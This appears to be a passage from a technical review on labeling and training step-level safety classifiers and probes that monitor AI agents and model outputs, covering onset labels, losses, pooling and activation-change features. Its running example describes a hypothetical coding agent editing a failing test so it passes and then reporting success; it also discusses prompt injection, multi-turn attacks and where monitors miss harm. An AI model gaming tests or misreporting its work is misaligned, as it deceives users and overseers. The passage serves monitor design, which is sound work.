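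| Step | What the agent does | Inherit | Exclude | Negative | Own class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Works on the function; one test keeps failing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Acceptable |
| 5 | Changes the expected value in the failing test | 1 | 1 | 1 | Onset |
| 6 | Runs the tests; all five pass | 1 | – | 0 | Continuation |
| 7 | Reports that all five tests pass | 1 | – | 0 | Continuation |
| 8 | Deletes temporary files and saves the work | 1 | – | 0 | Continuation |
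| 9 | Restores the expected value and tells the user what it did | 1 | – | 0 | Acceptable |

**Inheriting the label.** If $y_t$ is the state label at step $t$, the inherited label is $\max(y_1,\dots,y_t)$, which stays at 1 once any step is labeled 1. A classifier trained on it learns to detect whether the agent has tampered with a test at any point so far. Four of the five positive labels are on steps after the edit, and the easiest way to predict them correctly is to find the edit in the history and keep the score high from then on. At step 9, the classifier flags an agent that has just repaired the damage and admitted the tampering.

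If the history is too long for the classifier to read, the result is worse, because the classifier then learns from steps 6 and 8 that running tests and saving files are suspicious.

The labels on steps after the onset matter little if the first alarm ends the episode, and *Kelp* uses this argument to justify scores that never return to safe. But this applies only in deployment, and only if the classifier catches the onset. During training, the later steps still affect what the classifier learns.

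**Excluding the steps.** The classifier now gets one positive example, the edit, and four negatives. Training doesn't reward it for looking back for an old offense, because no training example contains one. For the same reason, its scores after step 5 are unreliable. If an agent tampers with a test at step 5 and switches off a log at step 50, the classifier has to score the second offense in a kind of transcript that was absent from its training data. Exclusion also discards the evidence that continuation steps provide when normal models usually recover.

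A developer can exclude fewer steps. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks when a risk becomes visible, when the agent breaks the rule, and the last point at which intervention can prevent the harm. It excludes only the steps after that point.

**Counting the steps as negatives.** This labels only onsets as positive. The classifier has to score step 5 high and step 6 low, although the edit is in the history of both, so it must learn to react to what has just changed. It would also correctly give step 9 a low score. But the agent misleads the user at step 7, and the negative label trains the classifier to treat this as acceptable.

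For harmful text the problem is more severe, because a content filter must also recognize the middle of a weapons recipe. The recipe's second sentence may be worded much like the first, yet the two get opposite labels. Small annotation errors also do more damage here. If an annotator marks the onset one step late, the real onset becomes a negative example and a continuation becomes the only positive one.

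**Giving continuation steps their own class.** The classifier chooses among acceptable, onset and continuation, so it no longer has to treat step 7 as acceptable or give it the same label as step 5. If it misses the onset, a high continuation score can still raise an alarm. At step 9 the correct label returns to acceptable. Annotators have more work because they must decide when a continuation ends. The classifier's task is also harder, because the same words can be an onset in one transcript and a continuation in another.

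No published experiment appears to have trained the same safety classifier under all four treatments, so the choice depends on what the classifier is for. A filter that stops a response at the first alarm loses little by using inherited labels. Separate classes are more useful for a monitor that watches an agent for hours. In either case, it is useful to record both the onset and any point of recovery, because a developer can later produce any of the four sets of labels from them. Inherited labels alone don't preserve the point of recovery.

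### First-error labels in mathematics

Researchers in mathematical reasoning have faced this choice for longer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, across 75,000 model-written solutions. They trained a process reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions. It did this better than a model trained only on whether the final answer was right. For a wrong solution, they used labels only up to and including the first incorrect step.

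*Let's Verify Step by Step* gives practical reasons for labeling solutions only up to the first error. Stopping there kept the comparison with final-answer training simple, and the researchers expected later labels to give their method an even greater information advantage. It also kept the cost of labeling similar, since someone who checks a solution without knowing the answer has to find the first mistake anyway. The experiments compared step labels with answer labels, so they provide no evidence on whether a classifier learns more from the first error than from later ones.

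The practice continued after those reasons no longer applied. In their early experiments, Zhang and colleagues removed all steps after the first error, reasoning that the validity of these steps no longer mattered and that they might confuse the model. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) stops at the same point because the correctness of later steps is hard to define, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives much the same reason for training a model to predict only the position of the first error.

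Others let later steps inherit the error label. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes labeling every step after the first error as incorrect. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) makes this approach more coherent by labeling prefixes instead of steps. A label of 1 means the solution so far contains an error, which stays true whatever steps follow, so the classifier isn't trained to treat a sound step as unsound. Safety developers who use inherited labels could adopt the same definition, provided that whoever reads the score knows it describes the record so far and not the model's current behavior.

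Neither approach suits work whose steps are partly independent. *BioPRM* (2026) checks laboratory protocols, where an early error does not automatically make later steps wrong. If a protocol gives the wrong temperature in step 2, the instruction to label the tubes in step 6 can still be correct. BioPRM therefore labels each place where a violation occurs, and one protocol can have several. An agent's run is often more like a protocol than a proof, especially when it covers several tasks.

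### Recovery

First-error labels became harder to defend when models began to write long chains of reasoning in which they notice and fix their own mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested whether three existing process reward models would recognize solutions with correct final answers as correct. In one set of solutions every step was correct, and in the other the model had made a mistake and corrected it. Accuracy was lower on the second set, falling from 98% to 88% for the best reward model, from 93% to 59% for another and from 79% to 27% for the third. A safety classifier that keeps penalizing a model for an offense it has already corrected would show the same pattern.

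Yang and colleagues then labeled the steps after an error by two rules. A step that builds on the error is also labeled incorrect, which they call error propagation. A step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach is labeled correct, which they call error cessation. They used a language model to apply the rules and trained a new reward model on the resulting labels. The reward model reached an F1 of 0.83 at judging individual steps, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative.

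The new rules may not fully explain this encouraging result. The test solutions came from the same model that had written training solutions for the new reward model, but not for the existing ones. The other models also made different kinds of errors. One trained on the labels from Lightman and colleagues accepted too many steps. It recognized 96% of the correct steps, but only 64% of the steps it called correct were. So although leaving out everything after the first error can make a classifier unforgiving, it can also make one too lenient toward steps that build on the mistake.

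The two rules apply fairly well to the coding agent. Running the altered tests and reporting that they pass both build on the edit, and restoring the expected value ends the bad behavior. The rules don't settle which label to use if the agent conceals the edit and moves on to an unrelated task, such as formatting the documentation. A monitor of the agent's current conduct could label the new work acceptable because it doesn't build on the edit. But the user still has a corrupted test and doesn't know it, so a monitor of the finished work should keep the bad label, as in the original eight-step example.

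Harmful text is different again, because a later sentence can't take back what a reader has already seen. One response in the dataset of Li and colleagues answers four requests in turn: sort some numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to break into someone's email, and suggest a healthy breakfast. The model condemns hacking before giving the instructions, and afterwards asks the reader not to follow them. This second disclaimer doesn't withdraw the instructions, though an annotator might mistake it for a recovery. The model then gives a recipe for a spinach and mushroom omelet. Sentence-by-sentence labels can return to harmless at the recipe, while Qwen3Guard's rule would still label it unsafe because of the earlier instructions. A classifier can fit that label only by reacting to those instructions or by wrongly learning to associate the recipe's content with harm.

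## Training on rare transitions: sampling, negatives and loss functions

A developer who labels only onsets as bad has far fewer positive examples to train on. Itkin's two rates for false passages, 0.0044 after a true token and 0.907 after a false one, show how many fewer. Over a long text, the share of false tokens settles at

$$\frac{0.0044}{0.0044+(1-0.907)}\approx 0.045$$

A new false passage begins where a false token follows a true one, which happens at (1 − 0.045) × 0.0044, or about 0.42%, of all tokens. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore has about 4,500 false tokens but only 420 beginnings. Labeling only the beginnings (onset labels) instead of every false token (state labels) makes positives about eleven times rarer, because a false passage lasts about eleven tokens on average. The number of negatives per positive rises from 21 to 237. The difference is larger for behavior that lasts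 longer. A harmful answer of 300 tokens has 300 positives under state labels but only one under onset labels.

With so few positives, a classifier can reach a low loss without learning to distinguish onsets from other tokens. One that gives every token a probability of 0.0042 has an average cross-entropy of only 0.027 nats. Training also becomes erratic, because a random batch of 256 tokens averages about one onset, and about a third of batches contain none.

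### Weighting, oversampling and calibration

The usual remedies are to make each positive count for more or to show it more often. Class weighting multiplies the loss on positives by a factor $w$:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_t\big[w\,y_t\log p_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) weights whole responses. Each harmful response gets a weight equal to the number of safe responses divided by the number of harmful ones, so the two classes count equally overall. Resampling instead draws positives more often or discards most of the negatives. On average it changes the loss as weighting does, but it can put several onsets in every batch, whereas with weighting, onsets produce a large update in some batches and none in others.

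Neither method adds information, because the number of distinct onsets is still 420. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many examples a probe needs, based on probes trained on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels. In one task, which was to distinguish true statements from false ones, a probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to the lowest error it could reach. A probe on the largest (72 billion) needed 240. Half of these labels were positive, so the equivalent here would be 420 onsets and 420 negatives. Those 840 labels are about a tenth of the number needed for the small model and more than three times the number needed for the large one. Onsets in long transcripts are probably harder to learn than short factual statements, so they may require more labels.

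Both remedies also inflate the classifier's probabilities. If $\tilde p$ is the probability from a classifier trained with weight $w$, the developer can recover the probability $p$ that fits the original data by subtracting a constant from the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}-\log w$$

For oversampling, $w$ is the factor by which sampling raises the odds of a positive. Balancing the onsets above against the other tokens gives $w = 237$, so the constant is ln 237, or 5.47. A token with a true onset probability of 0.10 then gets a raw score of 0.96, which the correction brings back to 0.10.

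The correction keeps the scores in the same order, so it makes no difference to a developer who sets the alarm threshold by testing for a given false-alarm rate. It matters when a system combines probabilities over many steps. An average token would have a raw score of 0.5, and combining ten such scores would give a 99.9% chance that bad behavior had started at one of those tokens. With corrected scores, the chance is 4%.

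The formula assumes that sampling depended only on the label. If the developer has also added many difficult negatives, no single constant is right for all inputs, and the scores need recalibrating on a held-out sample in which onsets are as rare as in real use.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes preliminary experiments with the version of the model that judges finished text. Qwen3Guard's developers started with equal numbers of safe and unsafe samples. When they doubled the number of safe samples and left the threshold alone, the model reclassified some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. The formula predicts this, because doubling the safe samples halves the odds of "unsafe". A score of 0.60 falls to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5, while a score of 0.90 falls only to 0.82.

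The developers used this effect to create their "controversial" label. They split the data in two, trained a strict and a loose model on one half with different class ratios, and had both label the other half. Where the two disagreed, they labeled the sample controversial. (Their description gives the extra safe samples to the strict model, which contradicts their own preliminary finding, so they may have swapped the names.)

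Onset labels change the ratio by a factor of eleven rather than two, so comparing onset and state labels at one fixed threshold would partly measure the change in ratio.

### Negatives with the same history

Rare positives also make it easier for a classifier to learn the wrong thing. If most of the onsets in a training set come from conversations about chemistry and most of the negatives from conversations about cooking, a classifier can score well by recognizing chemistry.

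The best protection is to pair each onset with a negative that has the same history and differs only in the next step. In the coding example, both transcripts would show the agent failing the last test twice. The agent then changes the test's expected value in one transcript and corrects a loop in the function in the other. The topic, the user's tone and the number of failures are identical, so only the next step can explain the difference in labels.

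Bayes' rule shows what such pairs teach. The log-odds that a step is bad divide into evidence from the step and evidence from the history:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid x_{<t},x_t)}{P(\text{good}\mid x_{<t},x_t)}=\log\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t},\text{bad})}{P(x_t\mid x_{<t},\text{good})}+\log\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid x_{<t})}{P(\text{good}\mid x_{<t})}$$

If every history appears once with a bad next step and once with a good one, the last term is zero throughout the training data, leaving only a log-likelihood ratio for the step. This ratio compares bad steps with acceptable ones. To get a ratio that compares a misbehaving model with a normal one, a developer could instead sample one continuation of each history from each model.

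In real use, however, the history helps predict bad behavior. An agent that has failed a test ten times is presumably more likely to cheat than one that has just started. A classifier trained only on balanced pairs doesn't account for this, so the developer would have to estimate the last term separately and add it back.

A developer can get such pairs by stopping a transcript just before the bad behavior starts, letting the monitored model continue from there many times, and labeling each next step. If the model misbehaves in a tenth of the continuations, 100 samples give about ten positives and 90 negatives with the same history. If it misbehaves once in a thousand, most of the computation goes into generating negatives, and someone may have to write the positives by hand.

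Existing datasets use looser versions of the idea. Qwen3Guard's developers paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the classifier would not treat "make" as a sign of danger, though it could still tell the two apart by the noun. One of Wu and Wei's prompts asks which printer makes passable twenty pound notes at home, and its harmless twin replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". Wu and Wei went further by tracking words that kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless prompts, then using those words in the other kind in later pairs. They did this because probes on several public safety datasets scored almost perfectly with just 32 labels, often because the words alone revealed the label.

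These pairs are not onset pairs, since the deciding words can be anywhere in the prompt and the text after them is the same in both prompts. Wu and Wei didn't test whether a probe trained on minimal pairs works better on ordinary traffic than one trained on ordinary data. The case for shared-history negatives therefore rests mainly on the argument above.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) created similar negatives for conversations in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, including conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns. The negatives included synthetic conversations that discuss security in the same gradual way but never turn malicious. These teach the probe not to flag a conversation merely because it is heading toward a sensitive subject.

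Safe text inside harmful transcripts is just as necessary for training. *SingProbe Technical Report* warns that a classifier can look effective by reacting to the unsafe question or to early keywords. Labeling harmless openings of harmful answers and full refusals of harmful questions as acceptable penalizes the classifier for doing this.

A classifier trained on transitions can also take the shortcut of detecting any change at all. If a developer makes positives by inserting harmful passages into otherwise uniform text, the onset is the only abrupt change in the transcript, and the classifier can get a perfect training score by flagging abrupt changes. Such changes are common in real transcripts, as when a user moves from tax questions to holiday plans, the assistant drops its formal tone for a joke, or an agent switches from a text editor to a web browser. If each session has ten of these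 changes and only one session in a thousand contains an onset, a classifier that flags every change raises about 10,000 false alarms for each onset it catches. The negatives therefore need to include many ordinary changes of topic, tone and tool.

An existing classifier's false alarms can show which negatives are missing from the training data. Garg and colleagues examined the internal patterns behind their detector's errors and found that the safe responses it flagged often had instructional, educational or fictional framing, which was also common in harmful responses. A developer could respond by adding harmless tutorials and stories as negatives, especially conversations that switch into these formats partway through.

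### Scripted and sampled positives

Well-behaved models rarely produce the harmful examples a developer needs. Qwen3Guard's developers obtained many of their unsafe responses from base models, which have not had safety training. Other developers prompt a language model to write bad behavior, or write it themselves. A classifier trained on such text may learn to recognize its author. If base models write most of the harmful examples and polished assistants write most of the harmless ones, the classifier may treat clumsy style as evidence of harm.

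Probes have an additional problem because they read the monitored model's internal activations. When a developer inserts a scripted bad step into a well-behaved model's transcript, the model processes text it would almost never have produced, and a probe may learn to detect that mismatch. The signal may disappear when a misbehaving model produces the same step itself, because that model was likely to produce it. The scripted transcript also lacks any trace of the model deciding to misbehave, which could be the most useful evidence just before the onset. Scripting the harmless twin as well means that the mismatch no longer separates the two classes, but the trace of a decision is still missing.

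Garg and colleagues measured a mild form of this mismatch. They ran one model's responses through a second model, trained a detector on the second model's activations, and tested it on the second model's own responses. They did this for all six combinations of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM3-8B. With their own detector, F1 dropped by at most 0.054 compared with training on the second model's responses. Their reimplementation of *Kelp* had one much larger drop, from 0.916 to 0.605 F1 on finished Llama responses when the training responses came from InternLM, although its live F1 fell only from 0.919 to 0.866.

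The harm from a mismatch therefore depends on the classifier. All of these responses came from ordinary sampling by models of similar size, so the results are weak evidence about scripted deception or sabotage, where the text may differ more from anything the monitored model would produce. The evidence on dangerous content is more encouraging. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on synthetic exchanges, and it stopped all but about 1.4% of attacks by human red-teamers whose exchanges had not been used in training.

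### Losses that use the position of the onset

The most common loss for a live classifier is the average cross-entropy over all tokens of the response:

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[y_t\log p_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

Qwen3Guard's live version uses this average, extended to its three labels. If a 300-token response turns harmful at the 21st token, 280 tokens have positive labels, and only one of them is the onset. A classifier that misses the first ten positives but catches the other 270 still gets more than 96% of them right, so the loss does little to train it to react sooner.

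Long responses can also dominate short ones. If a developer averages the loss over all tokens from all responses, a 2,000-token response counts twenty times as much as a 100-token one. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by averaging within each response first and then across responses. This gives every response equal weight, but within a response a long continuation still outweighs its onset.

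A loss from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, removes the continuation altogether. The classifier estimates the hazard $h_t$, the probability that bad behavior starts at step $t$ given that it has not started before. For a transcript with its onset at $\theta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{t<\theta}\log(1-h_t)-\log h_\theta$$

The first part penalizes false alarms before the onset, and the second penalizes a low score at the onset. The loss excludes steps after $\theta$. If the transcript never turns bad, the loss is the first part summed over all steps. The formula is the negative log-probability that the first bad step occurs where it did, which is the same as ordinary cross-entropy on onset labels with the later steps excluded.

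In the eight-step coding example, the classifier assigns hazards of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 to the honest steps and 0.60 to the edit to the test. The loss is 0.09 for the honest steps plus 0.51 for the edit, or 0.60 in total. If the classifier assigns only 0.05 to the edit, the loss rises to 3.09, and a higher hazard at step 6, when the tests pass, does not reduce it.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a hazard model to study what affects when a language-model agent first claims. At each step, the agent either defers or claims. The data have one row per step up to the first claim. An agent that never claims contributes rows up to the end of the run, all labeled 0. The hazard model is a logistic regression on these rows, with a separate constant for each step and terms for the experimental conditions. It was built to analyze behavior, but replacing the experimental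 conditions with activations or text features would turn it into a safety classifier.

The hazard loss excludes steps after the onset from training. As with any training that does this, if the classifier misses an onset, its scores on later steps are unreliable. The loss also depends on exact onset labels.

### Learning the position from whole-response labels

Garg and colleagues use hazards without any onset labels. Their detector outputs a hazard $q_t$ for each token and combines them into a running risk, the probability that harm has started by token $t$:

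$$R_t=1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i)$$

In training, they compare the final risk $R_T$ with the label of the whole response. On a harmful response, the loss is low as long as some token has a high hazard, no matter which one. Leaving class weights aside, differentiating $-\log R_T$ with respect to the log-odds of $q_t$ gives

$$-\,q_t\,\frac{1-R_T}{R_T}$$

The gradient on each token is therefore proportional to the hazard the detector already assigns to it. Tokens that look suspicious early in training come to look more suspicious, and the gradient approaches zero as the total risk approaches one.

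This worked well for classifying responses. Garg and colleagues report a higher live F1 than their version of *Kelp* in five of six comparisons. But they point out that crossing the threshold doesn't establish where harm begins. On one dataset with InternLM responses, the two detectors caught almost the same share of harmful responses when their thresholds were chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate per response on validation data. The median alarm came 3.7% of the way through the response for *Kelp* and 27.9% for Garg and colleagues' detector. Without onset labels, nobody can tell whether *Kelp* raised the alarm too early or the other detector raised it too late.

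Since the running risk can only rise, small hazards also add up over long texts. A hazard of 0.0001 per token gives a risk of 18% after 2,000 tokens and 63% after 10,000. A detector for long agent runs would need to assign extremely low hazards to ordinary steps, or have some way to reset the running risk.

*ADTGuard* tries to infer the onset of harm from the classifier's own scores. In the first round of training, every token of a harmful response has the label 1. After that, Wei and colleagues set each token's target to the share of the total rise in the previous round's scores that had occurred by that token. For example, scores of 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 give targets of 0, 0, 0.75 and 1, because three quarters of the rise occurred at the third token and the rest at the fourth. Training moves gradually from the original labels toward these targets.

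This requires no annotation and correctly lowers the targets for harmless openings, but it can reinforce the classifier's mistakes. If the score jumped at the word "poison" in a harmless introduction, the new targets rise there too, and the next round trains the classifier to repeat the jump. Wei and colleagues also penalize any fall in the score over the response, which makes it harder for the classifier to lower its score after a premature alarm.

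### The loss in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues also had only one label per exchange, meaning the user's prompt together with the response. They give the example of two exchanges that start with the same harmless text, after which only one turns harmful. Copying the labels onto every token marks the shared opening as harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, so ordinary cross-entropy pushes its score to 0.5. Negatives with the same history are very useful when each step has its own label, but they worsen this problem when a developer copies whole-exchange labels onto every token.

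Their solution has two parts. First, they average the probe's raw score, the logit $z_t$, over the last $M$ tokens, with $M=16$:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

This prevents a single odd token from triggering an alarm. Second, they weight each token's loss by a softmax of the smoothed scores, so tokens that the probe considers most harmful count most:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{t=M}^{T}w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

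BCE is the cross-entropy for a single token, and $y$ is the label of the whole exchange. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate, and the researchers set it to 1.

If the smoothed scores at four positions are −4, −4, 0 and 3, the last position gets 95% of the weight and the first two together get less than 0.2%.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
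|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.19 | 0.09 |
| Harmless | 0.94 | 2.93 |

If the exchange is harmful, the loss barely penalizes the probe for classifying the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm dominates the loss, which is appropriate when one alarm is enough to stop the response.

To test smoothing and softmax weighting, the researchers trained probes on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations from a public dataset. They then measured how many of about 7,000 red-team exchanges still yielded harmful answers. The probe with neither let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. A window of around 16 tokens gave the best results, and much shorter or longer windows did worse.

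The combination also beat two losses based on the highest score so far. The simpler one uses that maximum as the prediction at each token, so only the highest-scoring token receives a gradient, which can make training difficult. The other starts with ordinary token scores and gradually shifts to the maximum.

These results are good evidence that concentrating the loss on a few tokens makes a better jailbreak filter, but they aren't evidence that those tokens are onsets. Softmax weighting concentrates on whichever passage the probe scores highest, and in a dangerous recipe that may be the quantities in the seventh step. The evaluation can't show whether the probe raised an alarm at the onset or later, because it counted an attack as stopped if the alarm came at any point in the response.

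Smoothing weakens a classifier that reacts only to onsets. If one token in a 16-token window scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4 and the classifier raises no alarm. Smoothing depends on harmful content producing high scores for many tokens in a row, which is more likely with a recipe than with a single edit to a test file. For agents, a developer could smooth scores within each action but not across actions.

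### Pooling scores over long inputs

A probe that gives one verdict on a whole input has to combine its token scores, and the way it does so determines how well a short bad passage stands out. The simplest options, with $s_t$ for the score at token $t$, are

$$\text{mean: }\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}s_t\qquad \text{moving average: }\max_t m_t,\ \ m_t=\alpha s_t+(1-\alpha)m_{t-1}\qquad \text{maximum: }\max_t s_t$$

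Suppose 20 dangerous tokens in a 10,000-token text score 5 and the rest score −3. The mean is −2.98, almost the same as the −3 of a harmless text. A moving average with $\alpha=0.5$ reaches 4.75 after five dangerous tokens in a row, and the maximum reaches 5 at the first. But with the maximum, a single harmless token that scores too high causes a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores that high, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens triggers a false alarm 59% of the time.

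Pooling also affects training, because the mean gives every token an equal share of the gradient, while the maximum gives all of it to one token. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe with the mean and switched to the moving average only for testing. They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the study when tested with the mean, but with the moving average its results fell between those of classifiers 2% and 9% of the size of the main model.

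Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested pooling on much longer inputs. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and also chose the thresholds on short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, in which a request for help with a cyberattack came before, after or within large amounts of ordinary code.

| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
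|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, a learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Sum of several learned maxima | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over the whole input missed most attacks, and taking the maximum individual score caused many false alarms. Taking the maximum over short windows kept both error rates low. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked equally well but cost 22 times as much. Part of the difference comes from the thresholds, because one chosen on short prompts is too low for a maximum over a million tokens.

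The window probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, while the moving average missed only 5%. But the moving average also flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations designed to resemble those attacks. All these tests concern harmful requests in user prompts, so they show how to find a short passage in a long input, not how to find the point at which a model's behavior changes. An onset detector still faces the same dilution in an extreme form, because the signal it looks for may last for a single step.

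### Comparisons of training targets

*Run One, Get Two* comes closest to comparing the labels directly. Its classifier, ToRA, adds small trained components to Qwen3-0.6B that let the model check its own output as it writes. One version learned only from the label at the end of each text, while another also learned from 128 random positions in each response. For unsafe responses, these positions had inherited labels, and the smallest live version of Qwen3Guard located the onsets. The researchers set the thresholds so that at most 5% of safe responses would trigger an alarm, and tested on the 813 ordinary responses from Qwen3Guard's onset test.

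Live detection rose from 19.9% with final labels only to 83.5% with the additional positions. F1 on finished responses, the usual test, was about 81.5 in both cases. This supports the objection in *Kelp* that training on the last token leaves the earlier scores unreliable.

The contribution of the onset itself is less clear. In a pilot without the onsets from Qwen3Guard, ToRA detected 85.0% of unsafe responses, slightly more than with them, but the median delay was 25 tokens instead of 5. Training with onsets therefore seems to have made alarms earlier but not more frequent. But the pilot was a single training run, and Qwen3Guard found an onset in only 88.4% of the unsafe training responses. In the rest, the sampled positions were labeled 0 even though the response was unsafe.

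ToRA's labels stay at 1 after the onset, so the experiment shows the value of marking where the bad state begins, not of ignoring or downweighting what follows. The ablation in *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't test this either, because every probe was trained on the same exchange labels. No published experiment appears to compare the same safety classifier trained on onsets only, on all bad steps, and on a mixture of the two.

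A mixture could simply give the onset a larger weight in the usual cross-entropy. When false passages average 10.75 tokens, the onset needs a weight of 9.75 to make up half the total weight on positives. The simple calibration formula then no longer applies, because steps with the same label have different weights. If onsets and continuations are separate classes, the developer can correct for the weights by subtracting the logarithm of each class's weight from that class's score and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one.

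A fair comparison would use the same transcripts and negatives for all three classifiers and set each threshold to give the same false-alarm rate. It would also have to vary the amount of data, because the onset-only classifier is trained on about one eleventh as many positives in Itkin's data and could perform worse for that reason alone. The pooling rule also matters, because a 16-token average would erase the short peaks that onset labels train a classifier to produce.

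## Input features that measure change between steps

Besides changing the labels and loss function, a developer can change a classifier's input. Most probes take the current activation, $h_t$, as input. To detect when behavior turns bad, it seems natural to give the probe the change since the previous step, $h_t-h_{t-1}$.

If both probes use the same weights $w$ and no constant, their scores are

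$$\text{state: } w^\top h_t \qquad\qquad \text{change: } w^\top(h_t-h_{t-1})=w^\top h_t-w^\top h_{t-1}$$

The change score is simply the rise in the state score since the previous step.

### What subtraction removes

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first depends on the topic (0 for cooking, 4 for chemistry) and the second on behavior (0 for acceptable, 3 for bad). Most bad examples in the probe's training data were about chemistry, so the probe wrongly gives topic as much weight as behavior, with $w=(1,1)$.

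| Step | What happens | $h_t$ | State score | Change | Change score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless cooking | (0, 0) | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | Bad behavior starts | (0, 3) | 3 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| 3 | Bad behavior continues | (0, 3) | 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | Bad behavior stops | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, −3) | −3 |
| 5 | The user moves on to harmless chemistry | (4, 0) | 4 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| 6 | Harmless chemistry continues | (4, 0) | 4 | (0, 0) | 0 |

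Subtraction helps at step 6, where the state probe scores harmless chemistry above bad behavior but the change probe scores the chemistry 0 because the topic has stayed the same. At step 3, subtraction cancels out the persisting bad state along with the topic, so a change probe that misses the onset at step 2 can't detect the behavior at step 3 either. Both probes fail at step 5, where the change of topic gets a higher change score than the onset did.

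Suppose an irrelevant feature has variance $\sigma^2$ across conversations and correlation $\rho$ between neighboring steps. Subtracting the previous step's value changes its variance to $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. For a stable topic with $\rho=0.95$, the variance falls to a tenth of its original value, but for a feature with $\rho=0.2$, such as which tool the agent has just used, it grows by 60%. Subtraction therefore reduces an irrelevant feature's variance only when $\rho$ is above 0.5.

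A developer can give a linear probe both $h_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ as input, and the probe can learn to use the state, the change or a mixture of the two. This doubles the number of weights to fit.

### Task drift before and after reading a document

The best-known early use of activation changes was to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, email or web page that a model reads for a user. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) tried to detect the resulting "task drift", where the model departs from the user's task. They recorded the activation at the last token twice, once with only the user's task in the prompt and once with the document added, and trained a linear classifier on the difference. The injected tasks in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions, but the AUROC was still at least 0.99 at the best layer of each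 of six models on test data that included jailbreaks and malicious requests.

Their baseline is always the user's task, not the previous step. In the cooking example, this would mean subtracting $h_1$ at every step, so step 3 would still score 3. The method removes what was there before the document but keeps a bad state that persists after it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tracked a learned distance between the two activations as the model read the document. Averaged over 2,300 poisoned documents, the distance rose when the injected instruction began and kept growing as the model read more of it, so the first words gave a weaker signal than the complete instruction. The final distance was about the same whether or not the model went on to obey, so the method detects injected instructions even when they don't lead to bad behavior.

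A later test suggests that the subtraction may not be necessary. In *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model only the external document, without any user task, and classified the hidden state at its last token. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on the kind of data used in training and 96.2% on news articles with unfamiliar instructions. The activation-difference method reached 95.95% and 89.45% on the same data. The two methods used different classifiers, and accuracy depends on where each sets its threshold, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of subtraction alone. The clean documents were ordinary encyclopedia and news articles, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy on documents that contain harmless instructions.

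### How DART adds up changes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, extended the idea to whole agent runs. Their system, DART, targets attacks that unfold over several turns, where each request may be permissible by itself. It works as follows:

1. Divide the agent's context into segments. Each segment contains a new piece of input, such as a user message or a tool's output, together with anything the agent has written since the previous segment.
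2. Record the hidden state of the last token after each segment, at one fixed layer. The starting point, $h_0$, is the state after the system prompt.
3. Compute the change that segment $i$ causes, $\delta_i=h_{i+1}-h_i$, and score it along a direction $u$, which gives $r_i=u^\top\delta_i$.
4. Add up the scores so far, and raise an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold.

The direction $u$ starts as the average change in harmful runs minus the average change in benign ones. The threshold is the 90th percentile of scores on separate benign runs, for a target false-alarm rate of 10% on benign runs.

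The sum in the last step telescopes, because each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

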